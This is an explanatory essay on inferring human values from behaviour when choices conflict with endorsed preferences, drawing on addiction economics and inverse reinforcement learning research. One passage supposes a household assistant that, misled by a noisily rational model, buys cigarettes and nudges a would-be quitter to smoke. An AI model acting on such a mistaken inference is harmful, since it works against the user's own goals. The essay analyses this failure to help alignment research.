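# Inferring human preferences from conflicted choices: how AI systems can be misled, and what has been proposed

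## Values, choices and inner conflict: the basic ideas

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer from evidence what people value, so that programmers don't have to specify it all in advance. *New report* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes an abstract by Nate Soares that explains the motive. A very capable machine will do what its program specifies, and the specification may match its makers' intentions poorly. The most obvious evidence about values is what people do, but to use it, a system needs an assumption about how behaviour follows from values. The usual assumption is that people mostly choose what they prefer. Addiction, temptation and divided feelings make this assumption less reliable, because an addicted or tempted person often does what they wish they did not do.

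Suppose a man smokes on 27 of 30 evenings, says he wants to quit, and on one evening gives his cigarettes to a friend. A household system that has observed all this has to decide whether to put cigarettes on the shopping list. What should it conclude about what he values?

Suppose a man smokes on many evenings, says he doesn't value smoking, and gives away his packet of cigarettes. Judging his values by how often he smokes leads to the opposite conclusion from judging them by what he says. Giving the packet away doesn't fit well with either conclusion. If he simply liked smoking, he would have kept it, and if he could simply decide not to smoke, he would have had little need to give it away.

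### Three kinds of preference

A revealed preference is the preference that an observer attributes to a person on the assumption that the person chose what they preferred. The appeal of the idea, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe it, is that an observer can read a person's preferences directly off their choices and even put a number on their strength. The smoker's revealed preference is for smoking, at least if the observer looks only at the evenings. (Giving the packet away was a choice too, and it points the other way.)

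A stated preference is what a person says they want, whether or not anybody asked. His stated preference is to quit. An endorsed preference is one that the person, on reflection, wants to have and to act on. The remark and the gift together suggest that he endorses quitting, though neither the remark nor the count of evenings settles the question.

A person's behaviour, his stated preference and the preference he would hold on reflection can conflict, and any one of them can differ from the other two. If a smoker says he wants to stop and means it, his behaviour is what differs. If he is content with smoking but tells his doctor otherwise to avoid a lecture, only his stated preference differs. He might also smoke and tell everyone he enjoys it without ever having thought about it, although ten minutes' thought would turn him against it. In that case his words and behaviour agree, but both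 are misleading. With only two options, smoking and quitting, at least two of the three preferences must coincide. With a third option, all three can differ. For example, he might smoke every night, say he wants to give up altogether, and on reflection want one cigarette on a Saturday.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, similarly distinguishes several possible targets for an AI system, including the intentions people express, the preferences their behaviour reveals, and the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed. The last is close to endorsement but not the same. Following Hume, Gabriel points out that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any aim, including harming oneself. Endorsement adds the person's own judgement of the want, which philosophers call a second-order desire.

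One reason to look at what the smoker does in the evenings, instead of just asking him what he wants, is that behavioural data is plentiful. People leave records of what they buy, watch and click all day, and collecting those records costs far less than interviewing people. Behaviour is also harder to fake than talk. The smoker can easily lie to his doctor, but to fake a month of abstinence in front of a system that watches him, he would have to stop smoking for a month. Gabriel adds that a system attending to behaviour can respond in real time, without being given an instruction. But he also notes that choices provide little information about situations people rarely meet, such as emergencies, and those may matter most.

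### From behaviour to a reward function

In machine learning, a reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person values it. The smoker's reward function might give 3 to a cigarette tonight, 1 to an evening without one, and 40 to healthy lungs in twenty years. A policy is a full description of what a person does in each situation. The smoker's policy might include smoking after dinner if there is a packet in the kitchen and going without if the shops are shut.

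Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches, by trial and error, for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. This works well where the rewards are obvious. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of chess, where a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Cleaning a table has no such obvious scores, and a good life is even harder to score.

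Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from what somebody does to the reward function behind it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) stated the problem as extracting a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior". The smoker breaks the assumption that behavior is optimal if he really does want to quit.

A system could copy the policy without inferring a reward function, and for some purposes that is enough. But a copied policy covers only the circumstances in which somebody observed it, whereas a system with a reward function can work out a new policy when the environment changes. For this reason, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward function the most succinct, robust and transferable description of a task. The difference is larger still for the smoker. From his policy, the household system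 can predict that he will smoke tomorrow, but not whether he would be grateful to find no cigarettes in the house, which is what it needs to know.

The method can work at scale. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe to be its largest published real-world application, in which researchers used 110 million trips recorded by Google Maps to estimate what travellers care about in a route. The estimate had 360 million parameters, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Route choice is an easy case, though, because drivers may misjudge the traffic, but few regularly choose one route while wishing they preferred another.

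Even in favourable cases, more than one reward function fits a person's choices. A reward function that gives every outcome the same number makes any behaviour optimal, because no action could earn more than another. Many less trivial functions also fit the same record. Ramachandran and Amir illustrate this with a four-state problem in which at least three quite different reward functions explain the agent's behaviour. They conclude that the output should be a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess. To compute this distribution, a system needs a rule for how probable each choice is, given the values behind it.

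### The noisily rational choice rule

The rule that most researchers use is this:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × V(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, V(a) is the value of that action to them, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each option is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power of β times the option's value, divided by the total of these results for all the options. Better options are more probable, but worse ones still have some chance. The rule has several names, including Boltzmann rationality, softmax and the logit model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls it the standard model of human decision-making.

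The parameter β controls how closely choice follows value. Suppose one option is worth one unit more than the only alternative. With β at 0, the person ignores the difference and picks the better option half the time. With β at 1, they pick it about 73 percent of the time, and with β at 3, about 95 percent. As β grows without limit, the rate approaches 100 percent.

Choices depend on β multiplied by the gap in value, so choices alone cannot distinguish somebody with a mild preference and steady habits from somebody with a strong preference and erratic ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β therefore requires a calibration reward function, meaning a case where the values are already known. The survey adds that the usual practice in its field, which trains systems on people's comparisons between outputs, amounts to setting β at 1.

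*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies this formula, the Boltzmann rule, by assuming only that the person does well enough on average, by some chosen standard. The rule is the probability distribution that meets this condition and is otherwise as spread out as possible, so it adds no further assumption about how the person chooses. Economists derive the same formula differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always takes the best option, but the observer cannot see some of their reasons. Under a particular assumption about how those hidden reasons vary, the choices look random in exactly the way the formula describes.

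So the smoker's three evenings without a cigarette could be slips from his usual preference, or he could have had a sore throat that nobody recorded. Neither reading allows for an error that consistently favours the same option. As long as β is above zero, the option with the higher value is always the likelier choice, so a man who smokes nine evenings in ten appears to value smoking more. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use a nearly identical case, a daily smoker who wishes to quit and regrets smoking. They warn that a model could predict such a person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what he values.

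### Turning the rule round

The choice rule goes from values to choices. Value learning needs the opposite direction, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, supplies it:

P(values | choices) ∝ P(choices | values) × P(values)

The bar means "given". The middle term comes from the choice rule. The last term, the prior, is how plausible a set of values was before anyone observed anything. Multiplying these two terms gives how plausible those values are after the observations.

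Suppose a woman picks coffee or tea each morning, and she values either coffee one unit above tea or tea one unit above coffee. Each possibility starts at 50 percent. With β at 1, a coffee-lover picks coffee 73 percent of the time and a tea-lover picks it 27 percent of the time, so a single cup of coffee raises the probability that she prefers coffee to 73 percent. Three coffees in a row raise it to 95 percent. Two coffees and a tea leave it at 73 percent, since the tea cancels one of the coffees. The same calculation on the smoker's 30 evenings overwhelmingly favors the conclusion that the smoker prefers smoking.

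Ramachandran and Amir, who brought this Bayesian treatment to inverse reinforcement learning in 2007, stated that it requires a person who is trying to maximise their total reward and whose policy stays the same over time. Both requirements are reasonable for an expert showing a robot how to do a job, the sort of case they had in mind, but someone halfway through giving up cigarettes may well meet neither.

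### Four ways for choice and judgment to come apart

A conflict between the smoker's choices and his values could mean at least four things, which call for different conclusions.

He may have changed his mind. Suppose he smoked happily for 27 evenings, then his brother fell ill and he stopped. Each choice matched his judgment at the time. The first 27 evenings are accurate evidence about values he no longer has, so it would be a mistake to average them with the last three. A count of 27 out of 30 also omits the order of the evenings, and three smoke-free evenings at the end of the month suggest a change of mind far more strongly than three scattered through it.

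He may lack information. If he believes that his brand is harmless, he acts in line with his judgment, but that judgment rests on a false belief. He has wanted the same thing throughout, to enjoy himself without ruining his health. If the false belief is the only problem, his behaviour will change once he learns the facts.

The smoker may be ambivalent. Smoking gives him half an hour of calm and some company on the balcony, quitting would protect his health, and he has never decided how to weigh these against each other. He then has no overall judgment that his behaviour could violate. Reward functions handle this badly because they put every option on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such a scale assumes complete preferences, meaning that the person can rank any two options or count them as equal, and so neglects values that may have no common measure. Ambivalence also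 differs from counting the options as equal. If smoking and quitting were exactly tied for him, a slightly cheaper packet would be enough to make him choose smoking, but it usually doesn't settle the choice for someone who is torn.

Or he may act against his own judgment, lighting the cigarette while thinking it would be better not to. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or *akrasia*, a Greek word that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* translates as lack of self-control. Plato's Socrates denies that it happens. In a passage of the *Protagoras* quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, he says that no one who knows or believes a better course is open will continue with a worse one. Revealed preference makes nearly the same assumption. If Socrates was right, the smoker did think smoking best on each of those 27 evenings,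 and either he was ignorant of something or he changed his mind every night after dinner.

Philosophers also disagree about what a weak-willed person acts against. Richard Holton argued that the central cases involve failing to act on one's intentions, rather than on one's judgment of what is best. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) explains his qualification that revising an intention counts as weakness only when the person should not have revised it, which distinguishes weakness from an ordinary change of mind. *What in the world is weakness of will?* illustrates the difference between acting against judgment and acting against intention with a smoker who sincerely admits that smoking is not best for her but has never resolved to stop. She is akratic because she acts against her judgment, but she breaks no resolution.

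A resolution tends to leave traces that an observer can see, such as a promise, a date on the calendar or a packet handed to a friend, while a judgment can stay entirely private. The man with the 27 evenings left one such trace. It is decent evidence that he had resolved something that evening, but weak evidence of how long the resolution lasted.

Addiction may involve any of the four, and the same person can go through all of them over some years. A smoker may start without knowing the risks, continue because he is of two minds, resolve to stop and fail, and later stop wanting to smoke. Gabriel lists addiction, ignorance and severe discounting of the future as separate reasons why people prefer things that harm them, but they can easily occur together in one smoker. Theories of addiction differ on how much of the smoking each of them explains.

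## Why people choose what they later regret

Economists and psychologists disagree about why a man who says he wants to quit smoking continues to smoke, and each of their theories implies a different way to infer his values from his smoking. On one theory, the 27 evenings he smoked are about as good a guide to what he wants as an ordinary shopper's purchases. On another, many of those evenings were mistakes that an observer should ignore when inferring his values.

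### Smoking as part of a plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that addicts, even strongly addicted ones, usually look ahead and act on stable preferences. In their model, a smoker's satisfaction at any moment depends on how much he smokes now, on what else he consumes, and on a stock S that his past smoking has built up. In its simplest form the stock changes like this:

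change in S = c − δS

Here c is his current smoking and δ is the rate at which the effects of past smoking wear off. A larger stock makes him worse off overall, because it harms his health and earnings and makes each cigarette less satisfying than it once was. But it also raises the benefit of smoking another cigarette over going without. He counts future harm as part of a cigarette's full price, which is what the shop charges plus the money value of the damage to come. He counts as addicted if smoking more today leads him to smoke more later, which happens when a growing stock raises the benefit of the next cigarette by more than it raises the full price.

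A strong addiction of this kind has a tipping point. Smoking dwindles to nothing if the stock of past smoking is below that point, and otherwise climbs to a high level and stays there. A temporary shock, such as a divorce or a year at war, can therefore start a permanent habit. The model also implies that strong addictions end abruptly, since each cut in smoking weakens the reason to smoke.

Critics complained that Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction makes addicts happy. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier if someone took the drug away. So a smoker can consistently wish he had never started. If he smokes a cigarette tonight, the model implies that, given how much he has already smoked, he values it more than its price plus the future harm, as he weighs that harm. He may give the harm little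 weight because he cares little about his lungs in twenty years, since the model allows a rational person to discount the future very heavily.

The packet he gave to a friend is harder to explain with this model. A planner who had decided to stop might well give away cigarettes he no longer had a use for. But if he gave them away because he expected to smoke them otherwise, he was trying to prevent his own later choice. The model can't account for that, because it treats present and future smoking as parts of a single consistent plan. Becker and Murphy contrast this view with theories in which one side of a person joins Alcoholics Anonymous to weaken the other.

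The main test of the theory is how smokers react to a price rise that hasn't happened yet. Someone who ignores the future will smoke as before until the price changes, while a planner will cut down at once, because he expects to smoke less later and a large stock of past smoking will then be worth less to him. Early studies found that smoking did fall in the year before a price rise. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, doubted that this showed planning, because American states had enacted only 8 of 160 cigarette tax changes at least a year ahead, so few smokers could have known about them that early.

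Gruber and Köszegi looked at the months between the passing of a cigarette tax and its taking effect. Sales were a poor measure of smoking in those months because people stockpile. When California announced a tax rise from 10 to 35 cents a packet, monthly sales jumped from 6.68 to 8.71 packets per head before the rise took effect, then fell to about 6. So they used birth certificates, which from 1989 recorded how much most American mothers smoked. The mothers smoked less once a tax had passed, even before they had to pay it. A tax that would raise prices by 10 percent was associated with a fall in smoking of about 1.8 percent during that interval. New mothers are not typical smokers, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that smokers give the future no thought.

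If smokers cut down when they hear of a future tax, that doesn't establish that they carry out consistent plans. Gruber and Köszegi showed that a smoker who keeps breaking his plans would cut down too, and their data couldn't distinguish the two kinds of smoker.

### Plans that fail in the evening

The smoker who breaks his plans has a present bias, meaning that he gives extra weight to whatever comes at once. The psychiatrist George Ainslie gathered much of the experimental evidence for it, and the economist David Laibson put it in a convenient form in 1997:

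value now = U₀ + β(δU₁ + δ²U₂ + δ³U₃ + …)

U₀ is satisfaction today, and U₁, U₂ and so on are satisfaction in later periods. δ is ordinary patience (a different quantity from the δ in the stock formula), and β, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate. When β is 1, the formula describes a consistent planner. When β is lower, the smoker can decide at breakfast not to smoke that evening, because β reduces the weight of both the evening's pleasure and the later harm, and then smoke after dinner, because β now reduces only the weight of the harm.

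Gruber and Köszegi put this formula into Becker and Murphy's model. As evidence, they cited how badly smokers predict and control their own smoking. Of American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31 percent had stopped by then. Among those who smoked more than a packet a day, 74 percent of those who expected to quit were smoking five years later, compared with 72 percent of those who didn't expect to. Adult smokers tried to quit about once every eight and a half months, and 54 percent of serious attempts failed within a week. Gruber and Köszegi allow that a consistent planner could fail like this while experimenting to find out how hard quitting is, but they think it implausible that people learn so slowly.

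If they are right, an observer who sees him smoke can infer only that tonight's pleasure outweighs the later harm as shrunk by β. To recover what he values over the long run, the observer would have to undo the shrinking. Gruber and Köszegi do this by setting β back to 1 and judging the smoker's welfare by his long-run preferences. By that standard, smokers do themselves about $30 of harm per packet, and the best cigarette tax is at least a dollar higher than the consistent-planner model implies.

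Gruber and Köszegi argue that a small cigarette tax leaves a smoker better off by his own judgment at every moment, in the evening as well as at breakfast. The last cigarette of the evening is barely worth smoking even to him at the time, so he loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less tonight, and he gains from smoking less on all the evenings to come. For a large tax the argument fails, and somebody has to choose between his breakfast and evening points of view.

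Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed another account in 2001, in which temptation has a cost even when a person resists it. They consider how someone ranks sets of options, or menus, before choosing from them. Each option has a value u that the person sees in it and a pull v. The value of a menu is:

max(u + v) − max(v)

In one model of temptation, a person chooses the option with the highest total of value and pull (how tempting it is). The outcome is worth that total minus the strongest pull among the available options. Suppose an evening without a cigarette has a value of 5 and no pull, and a cigarette has a value of 3 and a pull of 1. With a packet in the house, the totals are 5 and 4, so he doesn't smoke, but resisting lowers the evening's worth to 4, from the 5 it would have been without the packet. If the cigarette's pull rises to 4, its total is 7, so he smokes and the evening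 is worth 7 − 4 = 3.

In both cases he is better off giving the packet away beforehand, by 1 unit in the first and 2 in the second. This distinguishes the theory from present bias alone, under which a man who is sure he will resist tonight gains nothing by giving the packet away. The theory also limits what an observer can learn from seeing him smoke, which shows only that value and pull together were higher for smoking. Evidence about value alone comes from how he ranks menus in advance, for instance whether he wants cigarettes in the house at all.

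### Paying to have fewer options

The economist Bryan Caplan, following the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, argues that addicts have unusual preferences, not an inner conflict. He distinguishes what a person cannot do from what a person doesn't want to do by asking whether incentives could change the behavior. A heavy drinker would put down the glass if someone held a gun to his head, so on this view he is able to stop but ordinarily prefers not to. When he says he would like to quit, he may only be saying what people expect to hear.

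The tax studies show that smokers respond to incentives. But the gun test establishes only that the drinker could have done otherwise, not that he thinks drinking is best. A man who lights a cigarette against his own judgment could also put it out for a large enough sum.

The stronger reply is that people go to trouble and expense to restrict themselves. Gruber and Köszegi distinguish quitting aids, which make not smoking less unpleasant, from self-control devices, which make smoking worse. A nicotine patch is a quitting aid, and any smoker who had decided to stop might want one. A self-control device is useless to someone who reliably does what he prefers, because he won't smoke if he prefers not to, and if he prefers to smoke, the device only makes it less enjoyable. Yet smokers bet with friends that they will quit, or announce that they are quitting so that failure will be embarrassing.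 In one study, participants tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit.

Economists call a step that people take to make a later temptation harder to give in to a commitment device. Willingness to pay for one is the most direct behavioural evidence of inner conflict. Low sales are weaker evidence that conflict is rare, because other products can undo the commitment. Gruber and Köszegi point out that if one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, another could profit from a drug to relieve the pain, so smokers who want to quit might still not buy the injection.

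### An experiment with phones

The main field experiment on demand for commitment concerns social media. In 2020, the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones for the study they report in *Digital Addiction* (2021; journal version 2022). Participants installed an app that logged their screen time. Before the experiment, they spent an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

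A random quarter of the participants received a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. They learned of the bonus three weeks before that period began. Anyone planning ahead should have started cutting down at once, since a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. Separately, a random 60 percent could set themselves a daily time limit for each app, with no payment for doing so. A change to a limit took effect only the next day, and most participants who reached a limit either had to wait for extra time or couldn't get any.

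While the bonus ran, participants eligible for it used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others, a 39 percent reduction. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Becker and Murphy's stock of past consumption would produce this kind of persistence.

But participants barely planned ahead. Between the announcement and the start of the bonus, use fell by about 5 minutes a day, mostly in the first half of that period, whereas someone planning ahead would have cut more in the second half. Allcott and colleagues estimated that the response was 12 percent of what full planning would imply. Participants knew that the apps were habit-forming, since they predicted quite accurately that the bonus would have lasting effects, but they mostly ignored this when deciding how much to use them. The mothers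 in the tax study seem to have looked further ahead, perhaps because a cigarette tax is permanent or because pregnancy had already made them think about quitting.

About 89 percent of the people who could set limits chose ones that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78 percent still had such limits in the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, access to limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. When Allcott and colleagues offered participants money to give up the feature for three weeks, 58 percent were willing to forgo at least some money to keep it, which people content with their use would not have done. Participants valued the feature at $4.20 on average.

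The study uses these results to estimate how strong the temptation was. In its model, people behave on the day as if an hour on the apps were worth γ more to them than it seemed when they were thinking ahead. Since the bonus of $2.50 an hour changed daily use by 56 minutes, it would take about $2.68 an hour to change it by a full hour. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks, or about 0.4 of an hour. Multiplying $2.68 by 0.4 gives a γ of about $1.09, so the temptation had the same effect as paying people that much for each hour they spent on the apps.

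Habit then enlarges the effect, because an hour less use today weakens demand next week. According to the model, removing temptation for good would eventually reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent. The 31 percent is extrapolated from a much smaller measured change. It assumes, for example, that the effects of past use fade at a constant rate. The model also implies that the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly. On the other hand, treating the limits as removing all temptation makes the main estimate too low, because participants often overrode them.

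Even at face value, the estimate implies that about two-thirds of the use would remain without temptation. A system that dismissed all scrolling as temptation would therefore be further from the truth, on average, than one that took all of it as a sign of value. But people differ widely. In the original study, temptation accounts for less than 10 minutes a day for 26 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, puts the share under 10 minutes at 22 percent and adds that 32 percent lose more than an hour. It uses the same 1,933 participants, so it doesn't replicate the result. Applying the same correction to everyone would correct too much for some people and far too little for others.

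Carrera and colleagues challenged the test itself in 2021, showing that people may accept a commitment because they think the experimenter wants them to, or because they choose carelessly. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept renewing their limits for twelve weeks, whereas Carrera and colleagues studied a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. They add that the people who used the limits most also scored higher on other measures of poor self-control, and that a second method, based on how much participants valued the bonus, implied even larger self-control problems. Carelessness is unlikely to explain twelve weeks of renewals, but the wish to please is harder to rule out, since participants knew that researchers were logging their phone use and the surveys had encouraged them to set limits that matched their ideal use.

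It is also unclear how much the limits helped. Participants spent about half of the saved time on other apps on the same phone. They reported less mindless use and less lost sleep, but the limits had no clear effect on overall well-being. Only 5 percent of the sample had been using an app to limit their phone use beforehand. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the available tools may be too easy to evade, that people may not know about them, or that people may not value the wasted time very much.

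### Cigarettes lit by mistake

When people want limits on their own behavior, that is evidence that they are in conflict, but the cause remains unclear. A time limit on an app would appeal to someone with a present bias, someone who finds resisting tiring, and someone who opens the app whenever the phone buzzes.

The last of these is closest to the theory in Bernheim and Rangel's *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004). Its three premises are that addicts' use is often a mistake, that experience sensitises them to cues that trigger the mistake, and that they understand this and try to manage it. A cue such as the smell of smoke can put the smoker in a "hot" mode, in which he smokes regardless of what he prefers. An earlier draft, *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (2002), explains that the cue gives him an incomplete picture of the decision without changing his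 underlying preferences. During his ten minutes on the balcony, then, he values smoking no more than he did before, but his values don't control what he does.

Bernheim and Rangel don't treat every cigarette as an error. In *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005) they say that addictive consumption is sometimes rational and sometimes a cue-triggered mistake. A simplified version of the idea shows what this does to the count of evenings. If h is the chance that a cue puts the smoker in the hot mode, and c is the chance that he would choose to smoke when calm, then:

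P(smokes) = h + (1 − h) × c

He smoked on 27 of 30 evenings, a rate of 0.9. If he always smokes when he isn't calm, that rate fits a man who is calm on 10% of evenings and never chooses to smoke on them (h = 0.9, c = 0). It fits equally well a man who is calm on half of the evenings and chooses to smoke on 80% of those (h = 0.5, c = 0.8). Only the calm evenings are evidence about his values, and the count doesn't show which evenings those were.

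A smoker's relapses might help show why he smokes. Suppose he goes two months without smoking and then lights up on his first night back at his old smoking spot on the balcony. A consistent planner needs a new reason to start again, such as a cheaper packet or a bad week at work. A present-biased smoker needs only a cigarette within reach, wherever he is. If cues are responsible, he should relapse in the places where he used to smoke, even when cigarettes are just as easy to get elsewhere. But in ordinary life these causes tend to change together. Becker and Murphy mention that most American soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam gave them up after coming home, and attribute the addiction to the stress of the war. Coming home also took the soldiers away from the places and people they associated with the drugs, so the theory of cues explains their recovery equally well.

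The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge separate motivation from pleasure in a theory that Bonometti, Ruiz and colleagues (2021) summarise in *Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience*. "Liking" is the pleasure a thing gives. "Wanting" is a brain process that makes the thing attract attention and draws a person towards it. People usually learn to want what they have enjoyed, but wanting and liking depend on partly different brain systems, and those for wanting are more numerous and easier to activate. Raising dopamine in parts of the striatum can increase wanting without the coordinated activity elsewhere in the brain that liking requires. Addiction is the standard example of wanting without liking.

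Dopamine's role in learning may help explain why the wanting lasts. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) describes dopamine as a signal that an outcome was better than expected, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. Unpredictable rewards, as in gambling, keep producing these surprises, so the behaviour becomes very persistent.

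Comparing the pleasure people report with the effort they make can suggest that their wanting has outrun their liking, but low ratings alone don't prove it. Suppose the smoker walks two miles in the rain for cigarettes and rates each one 2 out of 10. Becker and Murphy's planner could do the same. In their model too, a long habit reduces the satisfaction from each cigarette, and he makes the walk because an evening without one would be even worse. The observer also needs to know how the smoker feels on evenings when he goes without, after the withdrawal has passed. If those evenings are no worse than the others and he still makes the walk, pleasure and relief don't explain it.

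This theory is the most troubling for a system that learns from records of behaviour. According to Bonometti and colleagues, liking is difficult to measure outside a laboratory, while wanting shows up reliably in how often and how intensely a person returns to something. They therefore trained a neural network on a very large set of video-game records to estimate how strongly games attracted their players, and largely left liking aside. A system that used the same records to measure how much people valued the games would be treating wanting as liking.

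The accounts also disagree about how the household system could help the smoker:

| Account | What the cigarette reveals about his values | What would count as helping him |
|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | Given his existing habit, he values it above its full price, future harm included | Accurate information about the harm, relief from whatever stress sustains the habit, and otherwise respect for his choice |
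| Unusual preferences | He prefers smoking, whatever he says | Buying the cigarettes |
| Present bias | The pleasure tonight outweighs the later harm only because he gives extra weight to the present | Helping him keep to the plan he made in advance, for example with a limit he set himself |
| Costly temptation | Value and pull together favour smoking, and the value alone may not | Keeping cigarettes out of the house, even on evenings when he would have resisted |
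| Cue-triggered mistakes | Nothing if a cue set it off, and a real preference if he was calm | Removing the cues, and following the choices he makes when calm |
| Wanting without liking | It attracts him strongly, which may have little to do with how much he enjoys it | Weakening the craving, and judging the result by how his evenings feel to him |

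## What goes wrong when a system assumes people choose what they value

The noisily rational rule cannot represent most of these accounts because it leaves out cues, cravings and plans that fail after dinner. The household system can still apply the rule to the smoker, and it will get a definite answer.

### The smoker's month in numbers

Each evening he either smokes or doesn't, and the rule gives the odds that he smokes as:

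P(smokes) / P(doesn't smoke) = exp(β × (V(smoking) − V(not smoking)))

He smoked on 27 evenings out of 30, so the estimated probability is 0.9 and the odds are 9 to 1. Taking logarithms gives:

β × (V(smoking) − V(not smoking)) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The result is positive, so the system concludes that he values smoking more.

With thirty evenings of data, a standard 95 percent interval for the estimate runs from about 1.0 to 3.4. Suppose the system keeps watching until it has seen 300 evenings, and he smokes on 270 of them. The estimate is still 2.2, but the interval shrinks to between 1.8 and 2.6. More data reduces random error because random errors tend to cancel out. An error that favours cigarettes every evening doesn't cancel out, so if he really wants to quit, nine more months of watching only make the system more confident in the wrong answer.

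The packet he gave away hardly changes this. Suppose he gave it away on one of the three evenings when he didn't smoke. If the system records only whether he smoked, that evening counts the same as one when he had a sore throat. If the system treats giving the packet away as a separate option, it infers that this was his worst mistake of the month. He did it once and smoked 27 times, so its estimated value is ln 27, or about 3.3, below that of smoking. Going without, which he did twice, is only about 2.6 below.

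An assistant that acted on the estimate would put cigarettes on his shopping list and replace the packet he gave away, treating that choice as a mistake. It might also try to get him to smoke on the three evenings when he didn't, since someone who preferred smoking and never made a mistake would smoke on all 30. This would help a contented smoker who is sometimes distracted, but if he wants to quit, the system would be working against him on the only evenings when he succeeded.

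The same thing happens in an example from Evans and colleagues, in which a diner eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the diner prefers doughnuts and has to treat the café visit as noise.

Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), worked through a case of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work is equally tedious every day and finishing early is slightly better, so a rational person would do it on the first day or never. Alice waits until the last day, as people often do with tasks they care about. After six days, a model that allows only for random error gives a very high probability that the paper isn't worth the effort to her. When she finally writes it, the estimate returns to roughly where it started,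 because the model can fit all nine days only if her choices are extremely erratic.

A model can fit the data well even if it makes a false assumption about how people choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains why this is true of the maximum-entropy model, which extends the noisily rational rule to sequences of decisions. For any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen, there is a reward function with which the model reproduces the policy. If the person doesn't choose the way the model assumes, that reward function may not be theirs.

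### Knowing everything he would do

*The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, considers the extreme case of collecting more data. Christiano imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. For the smoker, the table would cover evenings after a quarrel, in a hotel with no shop nearby, and after a doctor has shown him an X-ray of his lungs. The system must find any reasonable approximation to what he wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem because the system has nothing left to observe, but he still considered it wide open.

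A system with the whole table already predicts the smoker perfectly, so it cannot improve by machine learning's usual standard, accuracy. But if it acts on those predictions alone, it can only copy him, buying cigarettes whenever he would have. To help him do better, it has to identify which of his actions were mistakes, which is why Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair".

The error model determines which evenings of the smoker's month the system should disregard. If errors are random, it should disregard the three when he didn't smoke, but if they come from cues, it should perhaps disregard most of the other 27. Two systems with the same table and identical predictions could therefore make opposite decisions about the shopping list.

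A wrong account of someone's values can also predict her behavior better than a nearly right one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A system that assumes she enjoys boring tasks will be right 99 percent of the time. A system that correctly identifies her goal could be less accurate than that if it makes small errors about her plan. Selecting the system with the best predictions would then favor the one that is wrong about her values.

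Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to object that finer detail would reveal the truth, since people study for an exam differently from how they read for fun. But they point out that something similar had failed in language modelling, where models that treated a sentence as a simple sequence had predicted the next word better than models that gave it the tree structure linguists describe.

Christiano doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals is any easier than describing everything they do. Human decisions come from many processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, so the most principled answer to what the brain is optimising may be reproductive success, which isn't what the smoker wants help with. Cognitive science might also conclude that the question has no definite answer. Christiano accepts that simple error models are adequate in narrow domains such as driving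 from one place to another, and Google Maps' route estimates support this. He doesn't expect such models to be adequate for designing a city or running a company. Guessing at a more elaborate error model is also risky. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) warns that a wrong guess can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Christiano argued that nobody had solved the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot solve it. They describe a person by two things, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is the process, with all its biases, that turns the reward function into behaviour. Together they produce the person's policy π:

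p(R) = π

Like Christiano, they assume that the system already knows π completely. It then has to infer both p and R from π, which is like having to name two numbers when you know only that they add up to 10.

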